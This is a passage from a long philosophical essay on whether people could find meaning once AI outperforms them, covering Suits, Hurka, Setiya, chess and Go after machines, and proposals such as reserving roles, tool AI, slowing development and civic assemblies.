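Suits took the title of *The Grasshopper* from Aesop's fable, in which a grasshopper plays all summer while an ant works. Suits's Grasshopper defends play by imagining a world where machines supply whatever people want as soon as they think of it. Nobody there has to do one thing to get another, so the only activities left are those worth doing for themselves, which Suits argued would be games.

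The definition of a game covers much more than pastimes like golf. Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), distinguishes games by design, such as chess, from "games by default", which in Suits's world include building a house, hunting and scientific research. Machines there could do all of this work, so anyone who does it by hand is choosing an unnecessary obstacle. One of Suits's utopians builds houses by carpentry because it takes more skill than ordering them. Another works on scientific questions that computers have already answered, and avoids looking up the answers, as people who enjoy crosswords do. A mathematician who ignored a machine's proof and looked for her own would be doing the same.

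Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of how utopia might fail. The carpenter and the scientist decide that life is hardly worth living if it is only a game. They persuade themselves, and then everyone else, that handmade houses are better than houses built by computers and that solved problems need solving again. People come to see the computers as enemies and ban them. Eventually they believe their carpentry and science keep humanity alive. If anyone could convince them they were playing games, they would feel their lives had been nothing.

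Suits argued against his own ideal better than most of his critics have. The utopians deceive themselves about the houses, but they aren't deluded in wanting somebody to need what they make, and games by default can't satisfy that wish. Banning computers does make their work necessary in one sense, because people then have to build their own houses. But the work is necessary only because they chose the ban, and they have to forget that choice for the work to feel serious.

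The philosopher Christopher Yorke objects that nobody can picture the games Suits had in mind. Suits wanted people to start inventing games good enough to keep utopians from boredom, but as Yorke reads him, he also ruled out most existing games. Utopians don't injure or deceive one another, which excludes boxing and the board game Diplomacy. They would also tire of chess if they had unlimited time to study it. Danaher thinks this is too strict. Good enough medicine could repair a boxer's injuries, bluffing isn't lying when every player expects it, and players can replace a game that becomes dull. He is less sure that people would ever stop needing things, because he suspects they would pursue status just as urgently once food and shelter were free.

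### The value of difficulty

*From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?* (Hurka, 2019) reports that people spent more than $109 billion on video games in 2017, so they evidently enjoy them. Hurka thinks playing games is also valuable apart from the enjoyment, mainly because good games are difficult. They require players to coordinate many smaller tasks, and in his view doing something complicated well is good in itself.

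He illustrates this with a deliberately artificial scoring system. Each goal a person achieves counts for one point, plus one for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Someone who achieves seven unrelated goals scores 7. Her score rises to 17 if four of the goals were means to two others, two for each, and those two were means to the last. The four then score 1 each, the two score 3 each and the last scores 7. Playing a game for love of the challenge adds a further good, because it is good to love something for the quality that makes it good.

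This score doesn't depend on whether the final goal is worth reaching, so automation leaves it unchanged. A woman who grows wheat by hand goes through the same complicated steps whether or not a machine would have fed her. But Hurka rejects Suits's claim that games are the highest good. He compares winning a major chess tournament with equally difficult political activity that frees a nation from oppression. The political activity has better results, and he argues that achieving something worthwhile also makes the activity itself more valuable. This is why people admire Nelson Mandela more than the chess champion Garry Kasparov. If pressing a button could cure any disease, people could still do everything that doctors do today, but their activity would lack the value that comes from curing someone.

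Hurka therefore accepts something close to premise 4, but thinks a world without useful work could still be better on balance than one that needs it. He cites the philosopher G. E. Moore, who observed that the best possible world would contain no compassion for real pain, because nobody would be in pain.

Other philosophers put less weight on difficulty. Tasioulas argues in his half of *Games and the Good* that the main good in games is play. C. Thi Nguyen thinks it is largely an aesthetic experience of one's own agency, such as the pleasure of finding an elegant move. Hurka agrees that games offer this pleasure but doubts that it explains as much of their value as achievement does. If Tasioulas or Nguyen is right, games would be worth playing even when they weren't hard, as when a father plays rock, paper, scissors with his small daughter. But games would then be less like surgery or research,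 and a surgeon who missed the challenge of operating might not find what she wanted in them.

### Activities with no end point

A person who has won one game can only start another, and this may come to seem pointless. *The Midlife Crisis* (Setiya 2014) discusses this problem through John Stuart Mill, whose father raised him to reform the world. At 20, while depressed, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at once, and realised that he wouldn't. If obedient AI carried out reformers' plans overnight, they would be in the position Mill imagined.

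Mill found relief in William Wordsworth's poetry, which gave him a pleasure that didn't depend on struggle and that would remain when the great evils of life were gone. Setiya doubts that having activities that are valuable in themselves is enough. He imagines a scientist who thinks discovery is worthwhile even if nobody uses it. She solves one problem after another and still feels that her work is futile. Answering every question wouldn't help her either, because she would then have nothing left to do.

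Setiya's diagnosis is that the scientist's aims are *telic*, from the Greek word for a goal. Each has an end point, and when she reaches it she loses the purpose it gave her. Setiya compares this to making friends "for the sake of saying goodbye", in a line quoted by Nel in *The Meaning of Life; or, How to Avoid the Midlife Crisis*. *Atelic* activities have no built-in end point. He told MIT News that they include reading, walking, parenting and spending time with friends, since nobody ever finishes seeing their friends. He advises valuing some atelic activities, so that the scientist would care about the continuing work of science as well as about each solution.

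This is encouraging for people in an automated world, because a machine cannot take a walk for someone. But Setiya was addressing people who had completed many worthwhile projects and found that these were not enough. People who never had such projects might find atelic activities insufficient too. Many atelic activities also consist of telic ones. Parenting has no end point, but on any given day it involves getting a child dressed, fed and to school, and a father who leaves all of this to a machine has less parenting to do. The scientist has a similar difficulty, because working on a problem means trying to solve it, and it is hard to try wholeheartedly when the answer is already available. People who do crosswords manage this, but few of them make crosswords a central part of their lives.

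### Cyborgs or players

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher considers two futures for people whom machines outperform. In a "cyborg" utopia, they would merge with technology, for example through brain implants, to keep up with machines. In a "virtual" utopia, they would stop competing with machines and devote themselves to activities in which little is at stake, above all games. A village football league could count as virtual in this sense, even though it requires no headset, because nothing important outside the game depends on who wins.

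Becoming cyborgs might make premise 2 false, since enhanced people could still make a difference to discovery and government. But Danaher prefers the virtual utopia, because the enhancements may be a long way off and people who upgraded themselves to stay competitive might never escape the pressures that make him want to end work. He also thinks players would lose less than it seems, because their skills, friendships and emotions would be real even though the stakes were low. Unlike users of Nozick's experience machine, they could really win a match.

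Like his case against work, this argument is less persuasive against a future in which everybody has enough money and some people still do useful things. The good that Hurka finds missing, helping to bring about something that matters, would then be a reason to keep useful roles.

### Meaning from other people

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives relationships more weight than games. He argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that meaning comes "mostly from human relationships and connection, not from economic labor". He points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He can spend a day trying to cycle faster up a mountain, and it hardly matters to him that other people are much faster. He expects that people will still be able to spend years on very difficult tasks, as they do now when they found companies or try to become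 film actors. He also stresses that he has no clear answers.

Amodei's cycling example shows that people don't have to be the best at something to enjoy it. But nobody depends on his cycling, so the example can't show whether people need to be useful. He also runs one of the world's most influential companies, so his life is a poor test of whether hobbies and friends would be enough on their own.

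In *Does meaning require authorship?*, the AI researcher Théophile Gervet took up this point in 2026. He credits Amodei with facing the possibility that AI will drive most of science and the economy, then asks whether people can still be "authors of history, or only its audience". A teacher wants to shape the next generation, and a doctor wants to save lives. Gervet fears that what such people do would stop mattering, not that they would run out of things to do.

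"History" is too high a standard, because most people who have led meaningful lives had no visible effect on it. The economist Noah Smith argues in *The end of the age of heroes* (Noahpinion) that even scientific heroism was always partly an illusion, since nearly all research adds a little to a collective effort. But Gervet's teacher is an author on a smaller scale. Thirty children a year learn to read because of her, and she would lose that if a machine taught them.

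Tyler Cowen, also an economist, expects the opposite problem. He thinks people alive now will have more meaning than they can cope with, because the stakes will be so high, and says that AI has made him busier. That may be true while the world is changing, but it gives little reason to expect the same for people born after the change is over.

Some evidence also counts against Amodei's claim that meaning comes mostly from relationships. In the late 1930s the US government paid unemployed writers to record the life stories of thousands of Americans, most of them elderly. Clara Collier reports in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* that researchers who analysed the interviews in 2025 found work to be as prominent a source of meaning as family and community, for both men and women. Jobs were scarce at the time, which may have made people value work more, but the finding still suggests that relationships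 were only part of what mattered to them.

### If AI is the better friend

AI that met people's needs better than other people do would also threaten relationships, some more than others. A pupil mainly wants to learn, so if a machine teaches her better, her teacher can hardly ask her to stay for his sake. An elderly man who needs help with washing might prefer a machine because it spares him embarrassment, but still want a person to talk to over lunch. The relationships least at risk are those in which people want one particular person, as they do at a father's funeral.

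AI could still weaken friendship, because friends give one another advice and attention, which AI can also provide. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) found that people felt more heard when AI wrote the replies they received than when people did, but less heard if they believed a reply came from AI. People evidently care who is listening as well as how good the reply is, though Bostrom may be right to wonder whether that preference will last. In a four-week trial of 981 people by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), those who used a chatbot most tended to be lonelier and to socialise less at the end. The cause is uncertain, because lonely people may have used it more. If people took their troubles to a chatbot because it made them feel more heard, their friends would have fewer chances to help them.

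Collier fears instead that a society in which only relationships mattered would be narrow and exclusive. At Versailles under Louis XIV, the duc de Saint-Simon had wealth and leisure and spent much of his life in disputes over precedence, such as who could wear ceremonial headgear in front of a duke. The upper-class women whom Susan Ostrander studied in an American city in the 1980s sat on the boards of charities, but few cared much whether the work achieved anything. One said that the "illusion of being useful" was what satisfied her. In the 1950s the Italian Americans of Boston's West End had warm, close circles of relatives and friends, and jobs mattered little to them. They also distrusted outsiders, bullied boys who did too well at school, and failed to organise when the city decided to demolish their neighbourhood.

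Collier concludes that when people's dignity depends on belonging to a group, the group starts to police who belongs. She prefers a society where people can earn respect for what they do. She also cites Adam Smith, who thought commerce had improved friendship because people no longer needed allies to survive. An automated society could keep that advantage if everyone had an income that didn't depend on their friends. Neither the courtiers nor the West Enders had such an income. An automated society would still need ways for people to earn respect from strangers. Games could provide some, since a chess club ranks its members by their results, regardless of family background.

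### Chess and Go after the machines won

Machines have been better than people at chess for nearly thirty years, but people clearly haven't given up the game. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997. Nautilus reports that more people play chess now than ever before, that Chess.com has passed 150 million members, and that top players use chess programs as coaches. Many Chess.com members probably play rarely, and the pandemic and a popular television series brought in new players.

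Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, lost to AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019. He explained that even if he became the top player, there was an entity he couldn't defeat. He later told *The New York Times* that he could no longer enjoy the game.

Other professionals kept playing and improved. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The moves became significantly better after programs overtook people. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried in the same position before, and these tended to be good. Some of the improvement may have come from copying the programs, which isn't the same as understanding them. Alberto Romero, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that learning from a superior intelligence doesn't mean keeping up with it. In his view, Magnus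 Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, can neither beat the program Stockfish nor understand what it does.

Lee had been among the best in the world, and that meant much less to him after AlphaGo. Amateurs who had never expected to be the best lost nothing, and they could now learn from Go programs. Research mathematicians are more like Lee, because they hope to do something that nobody has done before.

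### Why science may be different

Chess players compete against other people, under rules that exclude machines. When Magnus Carlsen beats a rival, it doesn't matter that the chess engine Stockfish would have beaten them both. A scientist is trying to solve a problem rather than beat a person, and no rule stops a machine from solving it first. A discovery can also be made for the first time only once, while chess players can start a new game every day.

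Romero thinks people watch Carlsen play chess because it is fun to see a human being play, but that in mathematics they just want to see the results. Nautilus draws a more hopeful conclusion from a similar observation about marathons. A fast car could cover the distance in about 12 minutes, but nobody thinks less of the runners, because the marathon was never a means of transport. Medical research is different because it is a means of curing people.

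Smith's great-uncle could multiply large numbers in his head faster than Smith could with a calculator. Employers once valued this gift, but now it is only a curiosity. Mental arithmetic had been useful, and it lost most of its prestige when machines took over that use, unlike chess, which people already played for its own sake. Mechanical watches did better. Cheap quartz watches nearly destroyed the Swiss industry in the 1970s, and Nautilus describes how it recovered by making intricate mechanical watches that people value for the craft. Even so, employment in Swiss watchmaking fell from about 90,000 in 1970 to under 30,000 in the late 1980s. If everyone had enough money, people could make watches or prove theorems without customers, but they would do it mostly for themselves and one another.

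Science could become more like a game if people agreed not to look at the machines' answers. The International Mathematical Olympiad already works this way. Teenagers train for years to solve problems whose answers the organisers already know, and they care intensely about winning. Until now, however, medallists could also look forward to careers in which they might discover something new.

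## Proposals for keeping people in active roles

Young mathematicians could still hope to discover something if universities or governments reserved some problems for people. Supporters of such proposals worry mostly about safety, jobs or democracy, and treat meaning as a further benefit. The proposals target different premises of the numbered argument. Reserving roles, building tools and slowing development would each stop AI from taking over everything, so premise 1 would be only partly true. Enhancing people would challenge premise 2 by making their effort count again. New institutions outside paid work would challenge premise 4 by replacing some of what people lost.

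### Reserving roles

A law, professional rule or contract can reserve a task for people however well AI does it. Since 2018 the European Union's data protection law has, with several exceptions, let people refuse important decisions that software makes about them on its own. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, though licensed therapists may use AI for support tasks. The contract that American screenwriters won after their 2023 strike stops studios from treating AI as a writer or from forcing writers to use it.

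The European rule protects the person the decision affects, and the Illinois law protects patients. The screenwriters' contract protects the people doing the work, but mainly their pay and credit. So laws and contracts have often reserved tasks for people, but very rarely to give them something worthwhile to do.

O'Neill and colleagues would divide work by what people enjoy. AI would take data entry, dangerous labour and routine logistics, and people would keep teaching, care, art and research. This is attractive as long as people do the enjoyable jobs about as well as AI does. Once AI does them better, pupils and patients would get worse teaching and care than they could have had, and a therapist's enjoyment is a poor reason for her patient to accept worse therapy. Heidari and Mohseni's two-part test for research, like the Leiden Declaration, reserves only judgment and responsibility for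 people. This gives up less of AI's benefit because AI can still do most of the work, but it leaves fewer people with much to do.

### Tools instead of agents

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich distinguished tools that make people dependent from "convivial" tools, which people control and use for their own ends. He counted the telephone as convivial because callers decide whom to ring and what to say. He called the opposite extreme a radical monopoly, as when planners rebuild a city for cars and people can no longer get around on foot.

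O'Neill and colleagues apply the distinction to AI. They would prioritise specialised systems that people use on particular problems over agents that make decisions for people. For science, they favour the "scientist AI" proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which would explain the world without acting in it. They cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, as a tool that already speeds up research in this way.

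Building AI as tools rather than agents deals with dependence and loss of control better than with the loss of discovery. Heidari and Mohseni's oracle counts as a tool because it never acts, yet it leaves scientists with almost nothing to find out. A scientist AI would also take over explanation, which was one of the jobs left for mathematicians after the Riemann proof. By contrast, an agent that did a teacher's paperwork would give her more time for the work she cares about. Which part of a job a person keeps matters more for their agency than whether the software is a tool or an agent.

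Developers have tried the approach on a small scale. The chatbot that gave Turkish students hints instead of answers is fairly close to what Illich wanted, and it largely avoided harming their learning. But the approach limits how much gets done, because people have to do some of the work.

### Mechanize and the Cosmos Institute

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up devoted to "the full automation of the economy", think this drawback dooms tool AI. Their essay *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where people can put barriers in the stream's way but can't change where it ends up. Three weeks later the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships and seminars for technologists, published Luke Drago's point-by-point reply, *Technocalvinism* (2025). The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides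 in advance who will be saved.

Barnett and colleagues infer from simultaneous and independent inventions that a problem often has only one efficient solution. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, found the same way to smelt aluminium. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, money and standing armies. Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never built carts, and that Europeans forgot how to make Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Simultaneous invention shows that several people will find something once many are looking for it, but societies may still be able to choose what to look for.

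Barnett and colleagues and Drago also disagree about whether people can refuse a technology. Barnett and colleagues argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and spread despite efforts to stop them. They say people have been able to forgo human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Drago objects that no evidence could refute this view, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up wasn't decisive. He offers solar power as a counterexample to the claim that people can't steer technology, since governments and investors paid for it while it was uncompetitive, until mass production made it cheap.

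Drago hopes that tool AI will improve as solar power did. Barnett and colleagues illustrate the obstacle with a cleaner. With a better vacuum cleaner, she still has to be in the room, but a company could build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms without her. Drago replies that more individuals want help with their work than firms want to replace workers, so makers of tools would get feedback faster. The comparison with solar power is weak here because buyers of electricity don't care how it is generated, and solar panels became cheaper as a whole, whereas human speed still limits a person with a tool. Drago claims only that such tools could keep people competitive for a long time, and he concedes that the market for them would shrink if ordinary customers lost their purchasing power.

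He also proposes giving everyone a personal AI, trained on their knowledge and loyal only to them, which would work and trade on their behalf. This might protect their income and bargaining power. But if the AI did business without their involvement, they would be more like shareholders than participants.

Barnett and colleagues defend full automation as desirable, pointing to medical cures for billions of people and an end to chronic pain. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* quotes Barnett as saying that much greater wealth would outweigh "the downsides of people losing their jobs". Drago's reply is mostly about income and power. He cites Barnett's own estimate of a 2 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within a century, and doubts that the owners of AI would keep supporting people they didn't need. Those dangers are serious, but the worry about meaning concerns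 a world where they have been solved. Neither essay includes much about what comfortable people would do all day.

Both sides also have a commercial interest in their position. Mechanize's essay ends with a job advertisement, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing the personal AI he recommends. Drago argues that people who believed automation was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit. His argument is slightly unfair, since Barnett and colleagues accept that people can bring automation forward or delay it. But this concession matters more than they suggest, because a forty-year delay, though trivial in the history of technology, would cover a nurse's entire career.

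Even if such AI is inevitable, countries don't have to use it for everything. A country that gave up automated factories would soon fall behind its rivals, but a country could keep human juries with little disadvantage. The pressure that Barnett and colleagues describe therefore threatens some reserved roles much more than others.

### Slowing AI down

Limiting how capable AI becomes would keep human work useful for longer. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute's concerns include disempowerment and loss of dignity, as well as national security and extinction. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Scientists could judge a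 system safe and controllable even if it left people with nothing to do, so only a lack of public support would keep it banned.

Agency is more prominent in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its supporters want AI that will "empower, rather than enfeeble" users, and want people to choose whether to delegate decisions at all. They also oppose any development that would irreversibly limit humanity's control over its own future. The institute lists among the supporters the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members also have jobs at stake. In the institute's *New Poll* (2026), more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely American voters backed human oversight of AI. Many of them may have been thinking of safety, so the result doesn't show that they would accept slower progress to keep people active.

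In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV urged governments and technology leaders to "disarm" AI before it weakened human relationships and critical thinking, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*.

Agency matters less in calls for a slower pace from inside the AI industry. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" by the end of July (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In the passage quoted by Reece (2026), they ask for time to address risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also argues mainly from safety, but he adds that society "must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. This is a good argument from agency, because citizens can't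 decide which roles to keep if companies have automated them before the debate begins.

No government has slowed AI to keep people in active roles. OpenAI paused training of its most capable model for a little over two weeks in the summer of 2026, but it did so for safety, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma in which no company can risk slowing down alone. Governments could solve that, but Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping both dismissed Amodei's plan. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legal speed limits but calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

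### The price of a year's delay

Delays can lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. An example with assumed numbers shows how valuable participation would have to be to justify such deaths.

Suppose that AI working alone would find a treatment a year sooner than a programme led by 2,000 human scientists, and that the treatment would save 40,000 people a year, giving each ten more healthy years. A year's delay would then lose 400,000 healthy years of life. To offset this loss, the average benefit of human leadership to each person who gains from it must be worth 400,000 healthy years divided by the number of those people.

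If only the scientists benefit, leading the research must be worth 200 healthy years to each of them, which is more than anyone lives. Perhaps the public also benefits, because citizens care that people are still making discoveries. If 100 million citizens care, the required benefit falls to about 35 hours of healthy life each.

| Delay | Healthy years lost | Break-even value for each of 2,000 scientists | Break-even value for each of 100 million citizens |
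|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 400,000 | 200 years | 35 hours |
| One month | 33,000 | 17 years | 3 hours |
| One week | 7,700 | 4 years | 40 minutes |

Some citizens might give up 35 hours of life to live in a society where people still cure diseases, but that is the loss from only one treatment. With a hundred similar treatments, each citizen would give up nearly five months.

It is also doubtful that small benefits to many people can outweigh 40,000 deaths. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon thought the rescuers should not wait, however many people were watching. If he is right, the benefits in the last column of the table can't justify the delay, even if every citizen would happily pay for them.

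The result changes if the delay harms nobody. Nobody dies if a theorem in number theory arrives a year late, so even a modest benefit to the people who prove it would justify the delay. Heidari and Mohseni's exception for urgent needs accounts for part of this difference. But it creates an awkward pattern, because the roles that can be reserved for people with the least harm are often those in which people are least useful.

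### Knowing that a task is kept for you

Someone in a role reserved for humans may know that AI could do the task better. If others reserve it only for her benefit, they are doing her a favour, not relying on her help. A doctor is in much the same position if her hospital has turned down a more capable AI agent and given her an AI tool instead. A cap on AI capabilities causes less of this problem, because a scientist can't compare herself with a system that nobody has built, and if she finds a cure, she is the first to find it. But she may still suspect that patients are waiting longer so that she can find it.

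Jury service shows that people can find a role worthwhile without being the best at it. Most jurors have far less experience of weighing evidence than a judge. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that judges in more than 3,500 criminal trials agreed with the jury in about three-quarters of cases, so replacing juries would have changed many verdicts. Juries exist partly so that the state must persuade ordinary citizens before it punishes one of them, and that reason would still hold if an AI system had better judgment. Jurors seem to benefit too. John Gastil and colleagues found that Americans who had seldom voted did so more often after deliberating on a criminal jury. Still, if machines made far fewer mistakes, an innocent defendant might reasonably ask to be tried by one.

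Amateur footballers don't need such a public purpose. They know their match matters to hardly anyone else, and they accept the rules because they want to play. A mathematician who ignored the machines' answers could enjoy her work in the same way, but she wouldn't be giving others anything they didn't already have.

Make-work is worse than sport in this respect because it depends on seeming to be needed. Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec (2008) paid students to build Lego figures, with less pay for each successive one. Students whose finished figures collected on the desk built 10.6 on average, while those who watched the experimenter take theirs apart built 7.2 at the same rates of pay. Nobody needed the figures in either group, so people can evidently overlook a lack of purpose until somebody makes it obvious. The experiment with the Rohingya refugees can't show whether a job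 helps people who know that nobody needs it done, because the refugees believed that aid organisations would use their records.

A role reserved for people is therefore most likely to give meaning when someone besides the worker has a reason to want a person in it. The Fields medallists make this case for mathematics in their statement, which Mint quotes. They argue that AI's ideas "would never become fully alive" without willing mathematicians to develop them, and that the "human transmission chain" between mathematicians would break. If they are right, keeping mathematicians benefits more than the mathematicians themselves. But their case would be weaker if AI could teach and develop ideas well, and mathematicians would then have to argue that people should understand mathematics for its own sake.

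It also matters who makes the rule. Workers have reason to feel patronised when their employer invents tasks for them, but citizens who vote to keep lawmaking for themselves do not, because nobody is humouring them. Unlike Suits's utopians, these citizens don't have to forget that they chose the rule, because making such choices is part of what they want to keep.

### Enhancing people

Enhancement would avoid this difficulty if it worked, because enhanced people might really be as good as the machines. Barnett and colleagues list better human cognition among the benefits of automation, and Drago mentions but does not endorse the view that people could stay competitive forever through implants or uploaded minds. Danaher's cyborg utopia is a version of the same idea.

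Nobody has done anything close to this. Brain implants have let paralysed people move a cursor by thought, but that restores an ability rather than raising anyone above the ordinary human level. Drugs are not promising so far. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave healthy volunteers stimulants that people take to improve concentration, then set them hard puzzles about which items to pack into a limited space. They put in more effort, but its quality fell.

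Even much better implants might not be enough. Engineers can keep improving a computer that doesn't have to work with a brain, so the brain could become the slow part. If the implant did most of the thinking, it would also be unclear whether the person had achieved anything. The attempt would also put heavy pressure on people to have surgery, since anyone who declined could lose her place to someone who accepted. The institute's declaration condemns an "influential fringe" that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself". Altering people to keep them active is a very different aim from replacing them, but they might still lose some of what they wanted to protect.

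### Civic, caring and creative life outside paid work

Another approach is to let AI take the jobs and to give people other places to be active. O'Neill and colleagues want people to base their identity on something besides employment, and propose more public deliberation, worker cooperatives and shorter working hours. They also recommend "collective self-limitation", in which communities decide together how much is enough. These measures would mainly replace the companionship, structure and recognition that jobs provide, and civic bodies could also give people back some influence.

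Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 brought together 99 randomly selected citizens and a chair, who heard evidence on abortion and recommended changing the law. Voters approved a constitutional change in a 2018 referendum. AI could summarise such evidence better, but the government had asked citizens what they thought the law should be, and only citizens could answer that.

Such assemblies would have to become far more common to give everyone a part. If each adult in a country with 4 million adults served once in sixty years, about 67,000 people would serve every year, filling more than 670 assemblies of 99, most of them presumably on local questions. A society with plenty of free time could manage this. However, one turn in a lifetime is still a small role, and the assemblies would be make-work if governments ignored them.

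The other Irish scheme, which began in 2022, paid 2,000 artists and other creative workers 325 euros a week for three years. The government chose them by lottery and found that they spent more time on their art than a comparison group did, but the payments did not give them an audience. An automated society could afford to pay everyone who wanted to write songs, and many would be glad to write them even if nobody listened. Those who wanted to be heard would need other people to keep choosing their songs over songs made by machines.

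Care has a similar limit. A government could give parents and the children of frail parents as much paid leave as they wanted, and volunteers could visit people who live alone. Most of this would be valuable even if a machine did the washing and cooking, as long as the person receiving care still wanted company. But the law can't make anyone welcome a volunteer, and an old woman who prefers talking to her machine has every right to send the visitor away.
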